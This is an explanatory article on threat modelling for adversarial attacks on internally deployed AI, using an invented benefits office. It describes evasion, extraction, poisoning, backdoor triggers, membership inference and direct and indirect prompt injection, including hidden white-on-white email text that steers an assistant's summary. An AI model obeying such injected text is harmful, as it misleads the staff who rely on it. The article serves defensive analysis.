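# Realistic threat models for adversarial attacks on internally deployed AI systems

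## Internal AI systems and the attacks they might face

Many organisations run internal deployments, which are AI systems that only their own staff or systems can use. A bank may score loan applications with a model that only its own software can call, and a hospital may give its doctors a chatbot that answers from the hospital's own guidelines. Many of these organisations conclude that an adversarial attack on such a system is unlikely because it is internal. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a model go wrong or reveal information by exploiting the way it learns from data and responds to inputs.

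That conclusion can rest on the belief that attackers rarely target internal models, or on the belief that someone who cannot reach a model cannot attack it. Whether the second belief is true depends on what "internal" means in a given case and on the kind of attack.

### Grades of network isolation

Network isolation means limiting which machines can exchange traffic with a system. Its grades are listed below, roughly from weak to strong, using working definitions rather than terms from a standard.

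1. Internet-facing with login: anyone online can reach the login page, but only staff credentials open it.
2. Office network or VPN: only machines on the organisation's own network can reach the system. Staff elsewhere join through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that makes a distant laptop part of the office network.
3. Private cloud: the system runs on a provider's hardware, in an area reserved for one customer and without a public address. The provider still looks after the machines underneath.
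4. Segmented network: the system sits in its own section of the network, and a firewall admits traffic only from a few named machines. Most staff computers cannot reach it.
5. Air gap: no network connection exists between the system and outside networks. Data goes in and out on drives or discs that somebody carries.

Egress control is a separate control that limits where a system may send data. An organisation can apply it at any of the first four grades.

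Moving up this list generally means that fewer machines, and so fewer people, can open a connection to the model. But the grades describe only connections, and people who can't connect to a model can still write its inputs. For example, an air-gapped model that scores tax returns still processes what taxpayers wrote.

### An invented benefits office

Consider a benefits office that runs two AI systems. The office is invented, and so are its numbers.

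The first system is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. It scores the 100,000 claims that the public files each year. A claimant fills in a form, a separate case-handling system stores it, and software turns the answers into 40 features, such as declared income, rent, household size and months at the current address. The classifier uses these to estimate how likely the claim is to be fraudulent. Claims with a low score go forward for payment and the rest go to an officer. The classifier is right 95% of the time, so it makes about 5,000 mistakes a year even when nobody attacks it.

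The 95% test accuracy doesn't measure how well the classifier handles claims designed to fool it. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) explain in *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning security, that test accuracy estimates a model's average error on inputs from the same source as its training data. A model can be badly wrong about rare inputs and still do well on the test, because rare inputs hardly affect the average. An honest claimant reports whatever happened, but a dishonest one can search for the rare combination of answers that the classifier gets wrong.

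The second system is an assistant built on a large language model. The office's 400 staff use it to search internal files, summarise incoming mail and draft replies, so it reads both the files and the mail.

Neither system has a public interface, so members of the public cannot ask the assistant a question or look up a score.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Threat modelling is ordinary practice in computer security. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. Their paper, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, describes threat modelling as thinking through who might want to abuse a system, what those people can do, how they might abuse it and how large the resulting risk is.

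The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (AI 100-2). The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), distinguishes three goals that apply to any model. The attacker may want to stop others from using the system (an availability breakdown), make it produce the outputs the attacker prefers (an integrity violation), or learn something confidential about the model or its data (a privacy compromise). For generative models such as the office's assistant, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the model's outputs.

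An attacker's capabilities are what they can access or control. The NIST list includes query access (submitting inputs and seeing the answers) and control over some of the training data, the inputs at the time of use, the model's parameters, or its source code. For generative systems, it adds resource control, which is the ability to alter documents or web pages that the model will take in while it runs.

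Knowledge comes in three broad levels:

- In a white-box attack the attacker knows the system fully, including the training data and the model's architecture. Researchers study this case mainly to see how a system holds up against the worst possible adversary.
- In a grey-box attack the attacker knows part of this, perhaps the architecture without the parameters, or the list of features.
- In a black-box attack the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the model and has at most its inputs and outputs to go on.

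Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces that are open for normal use. That reason mostly doesn't apply to an internal system, since outsiders can't reach its normal interface. So it helps to consider an attacker's knowledge and access separately. A former employee of the benefits office may remember all 40 features but be unable to submit a query, while a new clerk with a login may submit queries all day without knowing how the classifier works.

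A short but complete threat model for the office starts with a claimant who has undeclared earnings and wants the claim to score as low-risk. The claimant knows the questions on the form and suspects that software checks the answers. The attack requires no connection to the classifier. The claimant can write anything on the form, perhaps twice a year, and learns only whether the money arrives.

### The attacks

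Evasion is the alteration of an input so that a deployed model gets it wrong, and the altered input is an adversarial example. Write f for the model, x for the original input and δ for the change. The usual condition is

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In words, the output changes even though the change to x is no larger than ε. The bars denote a measure of size, such as the largest change to any one feature or the number of features changed. One white-box attack that Papernot and colleagues describe uses the second measure. It altered an average of 4% of the features in images of handwritten digits and produced the class the attacker wanted 97% of the time. Four per cent of 40 features is fewer than two, but a result on digit images cannot be assumed to apply to benefit claims.

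For example, a fraudster guesses that round figures look suspicious and enters a monthly rent of 612 instead of 600. The claim is still false, but its score drops below the threshold for referral to an officer.

The limit ε makes evasion measurable. It comes from research on images, where a small change is one that a person would not notice. Evtimov and colleagues argue that attacks limited to such small changes matter little in practice, because most real attackers cannot make such fine adjustments and have no reason to keep their changes small. They found that much cruder attacks are more probable and just as hard to defend against. A case in the NIST taxonomy fits their view. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by mathematical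 optimisation. For the benefits office, ε is best read as a limit on plausibility, meaning how far the answers can change before an officer would query them or the claim would no longer pay what the claimant wants.

Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020, ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US state workforce agencies used to verify identity, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. The attackers were trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. The public used ID.me's check directly, so the figure is evidence of attackers' motive and persistence, but not of how often internal models are attacked.

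Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters using its answers to queries. A clerk at the office could enter thousands of made-up claims into the scoring tool, record the scores and train a second model to reproduce them. Attackers often extract a model to prepare for another attack, since they can study a good copy freely and use what they learn to plan an evasion attack.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker alters the training data to change the resulting model. If the office retrains its classifier on past claims, a fraud ring could file many small, harmless claims that share an unusual trait, such as a particular letting agent, so that the next version of the classifier learns to treat that trait as a sign of honesty. The ring relies on the office to label these claims as honest, a variant that researchers call clean-label poisoning.

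How much training data an attacker must corrupt depends on the goal. For lowering overall accuracy, theory gives a threshold. If an adversary can tamper with a share β of the training records in any way it likes, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of e unless β ≤ e/(1 + e), according to a result that Papernot and colleagues cite from Kearns and Li. At 95% accuracy e is 0.05, so β can be at most about 0.048, or some 4,760 records in a training set of 100,000. An attacker who only wants one kind of claim approved needs far fewer, because in the subpopulation attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the number of poisoned records grows with the size of the targeted group and not with the whole dataset.

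A backdoor is a form of poisoning that takes effect only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The attacker plants training records in which an unusual pattern, such as a rent ending in 37 together with exactly 13 months at the address, always appears with an honest outcome. The trained classifier gives a low score to claims with that pattern but behaves normally on ordinary claims, so routine accuracy checks may miss the backdoor. The attacker has to control both part of the training data and, later, the input that contains the trigger.

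Some attacks try to extract information about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. A model usually has lower error on records it was trained on than on new ones, so an attacker who has a person's record and can see how the model scores it checks whether the error is below some threshold. If it is, the record was probably in the training data. At the benefits office, a correct guess would reveal that the person had once claimed benefits. Related attacks reconstruct parts of records or estimate facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of claimants with a disability. Language models can expose training data more directly, because they sometimes repeat passages of it word for word, including phone numbers and email addresses.

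The remaining two attacks target language models. Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single run of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. A staff member at the office might tell the assistant to disregard its rule about personal files and print everything it can find on a neighbour.

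In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in content that the model reads while working for the user. For example, a claimant emails the office and ends the message with a line in white type on a white background, telling the assistant to describe the attached documents as complete and verified. An officer who asks for a summary of the email gets a false one. The officer did nothing wrong, and Vassilev and colleagues note that in many such cases the user is the one harmed. They also describe a more damaging form, in which the injected text makes a model inside an email program forward messages to the attacker.

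### Connecting to a model and influencing what it reads

Network isolation restricts who can connect to a model, but an attacker who can't connect may still be able to influence what the model reads. The table sorts the attacks by what each one requires.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Connection to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Control over the content of an input | Not required, though queries help |
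| Model extraction | Queries and their answers | Required in the usual form |
| Data poisoning | Control over some training data | Not required |
| Backdoor | Control over some training data and a later input | Not required |
| Membership inference and related attacks | Queries and their answers, or a copy of the model | Usually required |
| Direct prompt injection | A user's access | Required |
| Indirect prompt injection | Control over a document or message that the model reads | Not required |

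Papernot and colleagues drew this distinction in 2016 when they sorted attacks on deployed models. They separated attackers who could set a model's inputs directly from those who could act "through pipeline only", meaning that they changed something in the world and the system's own sensors and software carried the change to the model. In one experiment of the second kind, researchers printed adversarial images and photographed the printouts, and an object-recognition model still misclassified them. A claim form works in much the same way as the printout, because the claimant writes on it and the office's own software delivers the answers to the classifier.

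Attackers have also attempted poisoning through the pipeline. The NIST taxonomy describes several large-scale efforts against the spam filter of Google's email service, in which attackers sent millions of messages to try to corrupt what the filter learned. They could do this without logging in to the filter because it kept learning from incoming mail. An office that never retrained its classifier on new claims would close off this particular route.

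Isolation still hinders attackers seriously, because without a connection they can't try an input, look at the answer and try again. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and all of the model's parameters. They also found that attacks through physical objects or projected images took far more effort than replacing an image file. The benefits claimant, who submits two forms a year and never sees the score, is therefore in a weak position. Someone who emails the assistant is better placed in one respect, because they can send fifty messages, each with a different hidden instruction, although they may never find out which of them worked.

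## Mapping who can reach the model, its inputs and its outputs

An access table records what each group of people and each piece of software can write to a system and what results they can see. For example, a claimant who files two forms a year and a stranger who sends fifty emails are both outsiders who can't connect to a benefits office's systems, but they write different things and see different results. The table is a sensible first step in testing the claim that nobody can attack an internal system, because each kind of attack requires particular access.

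### Drawing up the table

Start by listing the assets. Seven are enough for most systems:

- the weights, which are the numbers a model learned in training
- the training data, including its labels
- the live inputs
- the outputs
- the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that an operator gives a language model before each conversation
- the document store, meaning the files that an assistant can search
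- the logs, in which software records inputs and outputs for debugging or audit

An organisation that trains its own models may want a longer list. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) counts 15 assets in a typical system because it includes processing steps such as labelling and feature selection. Someone who can change the labelling step can poison a model without opening the dataset.

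The next step is to list the groups that might have access. The list should include software as well as people, since a nightly job that copies claims between databases has an account and permissions, as a clerk does. A language model with access to files or tools should have its own column. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security company NCC Group, recommends treating such a model as a potential attacker, because anyone who can add text to its input may be able to steer it.

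The next step is to mark each cell with R (can read), W (can write or change) or Q (can query). Someone who can write an input but never sees the answer gets a W for the inputs and no Q.

Filling in the cells takes two passes. The first copies the permissions that administrators have set. The second traces the data from one place to the next to find indirect access. For example, claimants can write the classifier's inputs through the form, even though they aren't on any list of permissions. The tables below put indirect access in brackets.

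### The benefits office's two systems

Suppose that the office trains the classifier itself and retrains it every year on past claims. Its table looks like this:

| Asset | Claimants | Clerks and officers | Data team | IT administrators | Case-handling software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | – | Q | R W Q | R W Q | Q |
| Training data | (W) | (W) | R W | R W | W |
| Live inputs | (W) | R W | R | R W | R W |
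| Outputs | (R) | R | R | R W | R |
| Logs | – | – | R | R W | W |

The classifier has no system prompt or document store. Claimants write the live inputs and, after a year, part of the training data. They also learn something about the outputs from how soon they are paid. Every mark in their column is in brackets, so a check of permissions alone would miss all of this access. Officers also affect training indirectly, since their decisions become the labels for next year's model.

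Suppose a supplier provides the assistant's language model and runs it in a private cloud, while the files stay on the office's own servers.

| Asset | Public | Staff | IT administrators | Supplier | The assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | – | Q | Q | R W Q | – |
| Training data | (W) | – | – | R W | – |
| Live inputs | (W) | R W | R W | R | R |
| Outputs | (R) | R W | R | R | W |
| System prompt | – | (R) | R W | R | R |
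| Document store | (W) | R W for own cases, (R) for others | R W | (R) | R |
| Logs | – | – | R W | R | W |

Members of the public can write to the document store because the office files its incoming mail there. They also see some of the assistant's output, because staff edit its drafts and send them as replies. They have only a remote influence on the training data, through text they publish on the web, which suppliers commonly use to train language models.

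Two of the other bracketed marks are easy to miss. The supplier has no account on the document store, but whenever the assistant answers a question, it sends passages from the store to the supplier's machines. An officer who may open only their own cases can learn about someone else's by asking the assistant, if the assistant has permission to search everything. The office can remove this second route by making the assistant search with the permissions of whoever is asking.

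### Turning access into attack paths

Bitton and colleagues divide an attacker's access into 11 levels. The right-hand column of the table below applies each level to the benefits office's classifier.

| Access level | What the attacker can reach | Nearest case at the office |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Every component | An IT administrator |
| Model | The exact model in use | The data team |
| Prediction | The model's outputs | Officers, and claimants in part |
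| Raw data | Data that will later be used in training | Claimants, for their own claims |
| Training data | The prepared dataset | The data team |
| Labelled data | The labels | Officers who decide claims |
| Validation data | Data for checking the model | The data team |
| Surrogate data | A similar dataset from elsewhere | Staff at another benefits agency |
| Score-based query | Answers that include a score | Clerks with the scoring tool |
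| Decision-based query | Answers that give only the decision | Clerks, if the tool hid the score |
| Sensor data | Whatever the system's sensors record | Claimants, through the form |

This scheme distinguishes between seeing a model's outputs and being able to query it, which a simple division into white-box and black-box attacks does not. It also has a level for people who can only influence what the sensors pick up.

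A second list covers the attacker's knowledge, from complete knowledge of the system to a general idea of its task. Eight experts compared the levels and rated access to the deployed model's file as the hardest to obtain, and access to surrogate or sensor data as easy. Poisoning attacks received fairly low severity scores, which Bitton and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of writing to a training set. That reason is weaker at the benefits office, where claimants add to the training set every time they file.

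To work out which attacks a given kind of access allows, Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, an open-source program that finds how an attacker could move through a network. The user describes the network as a set of facts, such as which machine holds the training data and which connections the firewall allows. The program then applies rules of the form "if all these conditions hold, the attacker gains this ability". One rule for evasion requires that a vulnerable model exists and that the attacker can query it and knows its task. Each new ability may satisfy a condition in another rule, and a chain of rules that ends at the attacker's goal is an attack path.

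The program also gives each path a risk score, which is the impact of the attack multiplied by its likelihood. If a path needs several steps, the program multiplies their likelihoods. If either of two routes with likelihoods p and q would be enough, the combined likelihood is p + q − pq.

The paper works through an example in which customers on the internet can query a model. In the first path, the attacker poses as a customer and searches for an adversarial example by querying. The likelihood is about 0.6 and the impact 0.33, so the risk is about 0.2. In the second, the attacker takes over the company's web server, uses it to break into the database of training data, and poisons the model:

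0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.10

The first three numbers are the likelihoods of the steps and the last is the impact. Poisoning does more damage in this example, but it scores lower because the attacker must first break into two ordinary computer systems.

These likelihoods come from a short table that assigns 0.35, 0.61 or 0.71 according to a rating, so they aren't estimates of how often attacks happen. The formula for machine-learning attacks also assigns the numbers in the opposite order from the worked example. The method is more useful for finding paths than for measuring their risk.

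If the company in the example made its model internal, the first path would close, because the attacker could no longer query the model. For the second path, poisoning, the paper's rule requires limited query access so that the attacker can submit the crafted input once the model is corrupted. If the office copied that rule, the program would find no poisoning path open to a claimant, even though a claimant can submit the crafted input on an ordinary form. The office would need to replace "can query the model" with "can get an input to the model" and add a separate condition for attacks that depend on seeing the answer.

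### Common mistakes in the map

Access maps should list the accounts that can use a system, but they often list the people who use it instead. Suppose a contractor wrote a script two years ago to test the scoring tool and gave the script a service account, which is an account for software. The contractor has left, but the account still works and nobody thinks of it as a user. To find accounts like this, the office should export the full list of accounts from each system, with each account's last login date and the name of someone responsible for it.

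Suppliers are also easy to overlook. An organisation that thinks of a private cloud as its own may forget the provider's engineers, and it may also forget a software supplier with a remote login for support. They belong in the table even if the office trusts them completely, because somebody else could use their accounts to get in.

More people can often read a model's logs than can query the model. Suppose the classifier's log stores all 40 features and the score for each claim, and the office gives a support analyst permission to read it. The analyst can't query the model, but a year of logs contains 100,000 inputs with their scores, which is more than enough to make a serious attempt at training a copy. Backups can expose the same data, as can spreadsheets that people export for a meeting and leave on a shared drive.

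The usual error with language models is to trust an internal service because only the assistant calls it. nccdavid advises treating any such service as if it were public, with its own checks on who is asking and what they may do. Otherwise, a claimant who can steer the assistant through an email may also be able to use the service.

Finally, an organisation can reveal a secret score through what it does next. If the office pays low-scoring claims in three days and the others take at least three weeks, a claimant can work out which side of the threshold the score fell on. A small change in procedure could also expose the assistant's output. At present a member of staff reads each draft before it goes out. If the office let the assistant answer routine emails automatically, anyone with an email address could send it a message and read its answer, and the public's column would need a Q.

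### Visible outputs without queries

Claimants who cannot freely test the classifier may still learn something about how it works from the results they see. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people who face a hidden classifier, such as a bank's rule for approving loans. They cannot query it, but they know the details and results of some earlier applicants, perhaps their friends. They use these examples to train their own estimate of the classifier. They then make the cheapest change to their own application that the estimate predicts will get it approved, as long as the change costs less than approval is worth to them.

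Ghalme and colleagues ask whether the bank gains by keeping f secret, if it has already designed f to withstand applicants who know it exactly. They define the price of opacity as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

where the first term is the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their estimate, and the second is its error rate when they respond to the real rule. A positive price means that secrecy made the bank less accurate. It can be large even when f̂ is a good estimate, because people who change their applications tend to end up close to the boundary between approval and refusal, and a small difference between f and f̂ matters most there.

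The error rate also counts qualified people whom the bank turns down. Many of the extra errors are of this kind, because applicants slightly misjudged where the boundary was, so the higher error rate doesn't mean that secrecy helps fraudsters. In some cases secrecy improves accuracy. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that describing the rule only partially can sometimes raise accuracy too, by telling qualified people enough to pass without telling unqualified people enough to do so.

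Applicants can pool what they know. Ghalme and colleagues mention a public project in Germany that collected people's data to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, a secret credit-scoring algorithm. The benefits office might face an online forum where 300 claimants post their answers and how quickly they were paid. At two claims each, that comes to 600 examples a year. These would be less useful than 600 queries, because nobody chose them to test a particular answer, each shows only a delay and not a score, and some may be false. Still, a claimant who reads the forum knows much more than one who has only their own two results, so the office should record this access as (R) rather than leave the cell blank.

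### How much access outsiders usually have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, measured how often organisations give outsiders each kind of access. Between April and July 2023 they recruited 271 people who worked with AI in industry and asked each about one project. In the most common arrangement, found in 32.8% of cases, third parties could submit queries and see the outputs. In the next most common, at 25.1%, they had no access to the data, queries, model or outputs.

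Another 25.1% of participants skipped at least one of the four questions behind these figures. Among the 203 who answered all four, about 44% allowed queries with visible outputs and about 33% allowed no access, so fully closed systems are common but not the norm.

Outsiders had no access to the model weights in 75.5% of cases, and the weights were public in 7.7%. As a result, outsiders had the access needed for white-box evasion in only 4.1% of cases, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion. In roughly 10% of cases, they could see outputs but could not submit queries, much like the claimants on the forum.

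Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that organisations allowed with the number that published attacks needed. They took the figures for attacks from surveys of 11 papers on black-box evasion and 40 on model extraction.

| Queries | Organisations allowing this many | Evasion papers | Extraction papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | about 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
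| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | about 15.5% | – | – |
| No reply | 19.1% | – | – |

Eight of the 11 evasion papers assumed a query budget of 100 to 1,000, a range that only 4.8% of participants reported. Most organisations that answered allowed no queries, very few, or an unlimited number. An attack that needs 500 queries would fail against the first two groups, but the third would allow enough queries for it. About 29% of participants allowed at least 100 queries. The minimum number of queries an attack needs varies a lot between evasion and extraction.

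The exact share of systems closed to queries is uncertain. Grosse and colleagues report that 48.1% of participants said outsiders could not query their model, but the table gives 36.5%, and they don't explain the difference. Both figures depend on what participants knew and chose to report, so they would not reflect access through a service account that an engineer had forgotten.

A more serious limitation of the survey for anyone assessing an internal system is that these results cover only third parties. A company in the 25.1% that gave outsiders no access might still let thousands of employees query its model. The benefits office would probably have placed itself in the same group, since no claimant can connect to the classifier, and its answers would not have shown that the public writes every claim.

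Among participants who said that third parties could not access their training data, about 42% had taken at least 1% of it from public sources such as the internet. Outsiders may therefore have written some of the data even though they could not access the datasets.

Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between the access organisations allowed and participants' knowledge of security. They suggest that the business model or the application may matter more. If so, many systems are closed to outsiders because outsiders had no reason to use them, and perhaps nobody has checked for indirect routes into them.

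The survey also predates the spread of assistants and agents, which are language-model systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools. The researchers excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so an office whose only AI system was an assistant might not have qualified. Newer studies address different questions. The interviews in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cover what professionals worry about and how their backgrounds affect those worries.

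Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production* and analysed 86 agents that were in use or on trial. Of the 67 agents whose main users were known, 52% served the organisation's own employees, 40% served external customers and 8% served other software. The sample came largely from events and professional networks around the University of California, Berkeley, so these shares may not hold elsewhere. In interviews, developers said they released agents internally first because mistakes there do less harm and staff could monitor the results.

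That reasoning makes sense for accidental mistakes, and for attacks that staff notice. But Pan and colleagues recorded who used each agent, which is different from who wrote the material it read. One agent in their case studies helps sales staff with customer care. Its users are employees, but its inputs probably include customers' messages.

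## Evasion when the attacker cannot query the model freely

An outsider who can write a model's inputs still has to find inputs that evade it. Some evasion methods require the model's weights, and others require its scores or decisions. Transfer attacks require none of these, so they are the main method left to an outsider once an organisation has isolated its model.

### Attacks that use the weights

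Anyone with a copy of a model can calculate how to change an input so that the model gets it wrong. The calculation uses the loss J, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to make the loss larger. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

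Here θ is the weights, y is the correct answer, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient, which shows how the loss changes when each feature increases slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction of each effect, so every feature moves up or down by ε. For a fraudulent claim to the benefits office, y is "fraudulent", and if a higher rent would increase the loss, the attack raises the rent.

The iterated version takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

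xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

The clip function pulls back any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value. The basic iterative method starts from x, while projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within ε of x. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tried all three methods on models that detect network intrusions. The iterated methods generally succeeded more often than the single-step method.

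An attacker who has a copy of the model's weights can run the model on their own computer, without querying the target. Any grade of isolation should stop outsiders from downloading the weights, but no grade helps once a copy has leaked, for example in a backup.

### Attacks that use scores or decisions

An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient by querying. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, added random noise to an input many times and recorded the score F that they wanted to raise:

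∇F(x) ≈ (1/σn) Σ uᵢ F(x + σuᵢ)

Each uᵢ is a random direction, σ is the size of the noise and n is the number of queries. Directions that produce high scores count for more in the sum, so the sum points roughly towards a higher score. The attacker takes a step in that direction and repeats the process.

Ilyas and colleagues made image classifiers give a specific wrong answer, which is harder than causing any random error. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, they succeeded 99.6% of the time with an average of 4,910 queries per image. On ImageNet, which has larger photos and 1,000 classes, they succeeded 99.2% of the time with an average of 24,780 queries. When the model returned only its ten highest scores, the average rose to 104,342.

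A benefit claim has far fewer features than a photo. Changing the classifier's 40 features one at a time takes 41 queries, including one for the original claim, so ten steps of the attack would take about 410. A clerk with the scoring tool could make that many queries, but a claimant could not, because even a login page keeps outsiders away from the scores. Segmenting the network so that only the case-handling software could connect to the classifier would also stop most staff. The queries may be easy to spot, since they are slight variations on one claim. Evtimov and colleagues recommend that systems stop processing inputs and revealing answers after several wrong inputs.

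Some attacks need only the model's decision. The attacker starts from an input that already gets the desired answer and moves it towards the input they want to submit, checking that the answer stays the same. For example, a clerk could take an honest claim that the classifier passes and a false one that it refers to an officer, then test the point halfway between them. Each query halves the interval that contains the boundary, so ten queries locate it to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two claims. The clerk would then repeat the search in other directions to find a point on the boundary closer to the false claim. A claimant who files twice a year would need five years for the first ten queries.

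| Method | What the attacker must see | Queries to the target | Isolation that removes it for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | Weights | None | Any grade, unless a copy leaks |
| Score-based attack | Scores | Averages of 4,910 to 104,342 per image in Ilyas and colleagues' tests | Login or stronger |
| Decision-only attack | Decisions | Mostly 100 to 1,000 in the black-box evasion papers that Grosse and colleagues surveyed, which is a figure for black-box evasion in general | Login or stronger, if outsiders can't infer the decision |
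| Transfer attack | Nothing | None | None, if outsiders can still write inputs |

### Why adversarial examples transfer

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model to stand in for the target. They run a gradient attack on the surrogate and submit the result to the target, hoping that both models will make the same mistake.

A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose that the target multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker moves every feature by ε in the direction that fools the surrogate. Let A be the total size of the target's weights on features where the two models agree about the direction, and D the total where they disagree. The target's score then moves by

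ε(A − D)

whereas an attacker who knew the target would move it by ε(A + D). With 40 equally important features, a surrogate that is right about 30 and wrong about 10 gives the attacker half of the full effect. A surrogate that is right about only 20 gives no effect at all.

Two models trained for the same task tend to respond similarly to many small changes in an input because they learned from similar data. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) notes that models pick up correlations that improve accuracy without reflecting any real cause, and that an adversary can exploit these. If both models have picked up the same correlation, one adversarial example may fool both.

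### When the attacker doesn't know the training data

Many transfer experiments give the attacker an unrealistic advantage by training the surrogate on the target's own data. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues removed this advantage in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021). One of their motivating examples is a hospital model that judges pain from facial expressions. Patients seeking drugs would like to fool it, but they can't query it and don't know its training images or its exact categories of pain.

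The researchers trained pairs of models on four public image datasets and varied how many classes and training images each pair shared, from almost none to all. The attacker could not query the target and had only one attempt, because the researchers assumed a failed attack would alert the defender. Other conditions favoured the attacker. The surrogate had the same architecture as the target, and the attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, almost a third of the range if values run from 0 to 1.

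Less overlap did not reliably weaken the attack. The correlation between attack success and shared training data was 0.82 on Mini-ImageNet but −0.43 on CIFAR-10. The correlation between success and shared classes ranged from 0.82 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, to −0.31 on CIFAR-100. On the two larger datasets, results also varied more between runs when the overlap was small, so an attacker with one chance could not predict how well the attack would work.

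Richards and colleagues then gave the attacker a way to reduce this uncertainty. Their modified PGD attack hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes, calculates a change, and averages the changes over 100 selections. The averaged change doesn't depend on any particular class, and the attack's success hardly varied with the number of shared classes. An attacker can use this method to estimate a minimum success rate in advance. The benefits office's classifier has only two outcomes, so a claimant has little to guess about its classes, and the main difficulty is the training data.

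Raff and colleagues cite this experiment for a success rate of "33% or lower", compared with 100% for an attacker with full knowledge. Neither number appears in the text of the original paper, which reports most of its results as heat maps. The text does give 35% for one setting on Mini-ImageNet, slightly above the cited maximum.

The two percentages also measure different things. Richards and colleagues defined success as the drop in the target's accuracy, so a 35-point drop from 70% would mean that the attack fooled about half of the images the model used to get right. Raff and colleagues describe the tests as real-world settings, but they took place on public datasets. For a claim form, 33% can illustrate the arithmetic but shouldn't go into a risk assessment as a measurement.

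### Tests on commercial services

Commercial image-recognition services are a more realistic target, because researchers don't know their architecture or training data. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) attacked four of them using 180 combinations of surrogate model, training method and attack. The services return their own labels, often several per picture, so the researchers had to decide by hand which labels counted as correct.

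| Service | Any error, average | Same wrong label as the surrogate, average | Any error, random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The two averages cover the combinations that used ResNet surrogates, a common type of image model. Mao and colleagues interpret them as what an inexperienced attacker would achieve by picking a combination at random. For the last column, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1 until the picture fooled the surrogate. This crude method beat the average on all four services.

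The one-step attack also transferred about seven percentage points better than its iterated counterpart, although iterated attacks usually do better against a model the attacker has. Mao and colleagues suggest that an attack that uses too much information about the surrogate is less likely to work on other models.

A skilled attacker can do much better than these averages. *S4ST* (2024) reports an attack that made services from Google, Microsoft and Baidu return a chosen wrong label for 69.6% of images using one surrogate model, and 91.7% using several. A response counted as a success if it included the chosen label or an equivalent, even alongside the correct label. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, warn that the field has no standard way to test transfer attacks, so published rates are hard to compare.

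The benefits claimant is in a worse position than any of these researchers. Public datasets contain millions of photos like those that commercial services label, but few benefit claims marked as honest or fraudulent. The claimant might have the 600 examples from the online forum, but these show only payment delays.

### Public base models as surrogates

Many organisations take a public base model trained on general data and adapt it to their own task. An attacker can download the same base model and use it to build a surrogate.

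Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how much this helps. They trained 60 detectors of faked face images, using combinations of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They attacked each detector with two methods and tried the altered images on the other 59. The first method, AutoAttack, combines several standard attacks. The second looks for changes that still work after slight rotation, shifting, scaling and noise.

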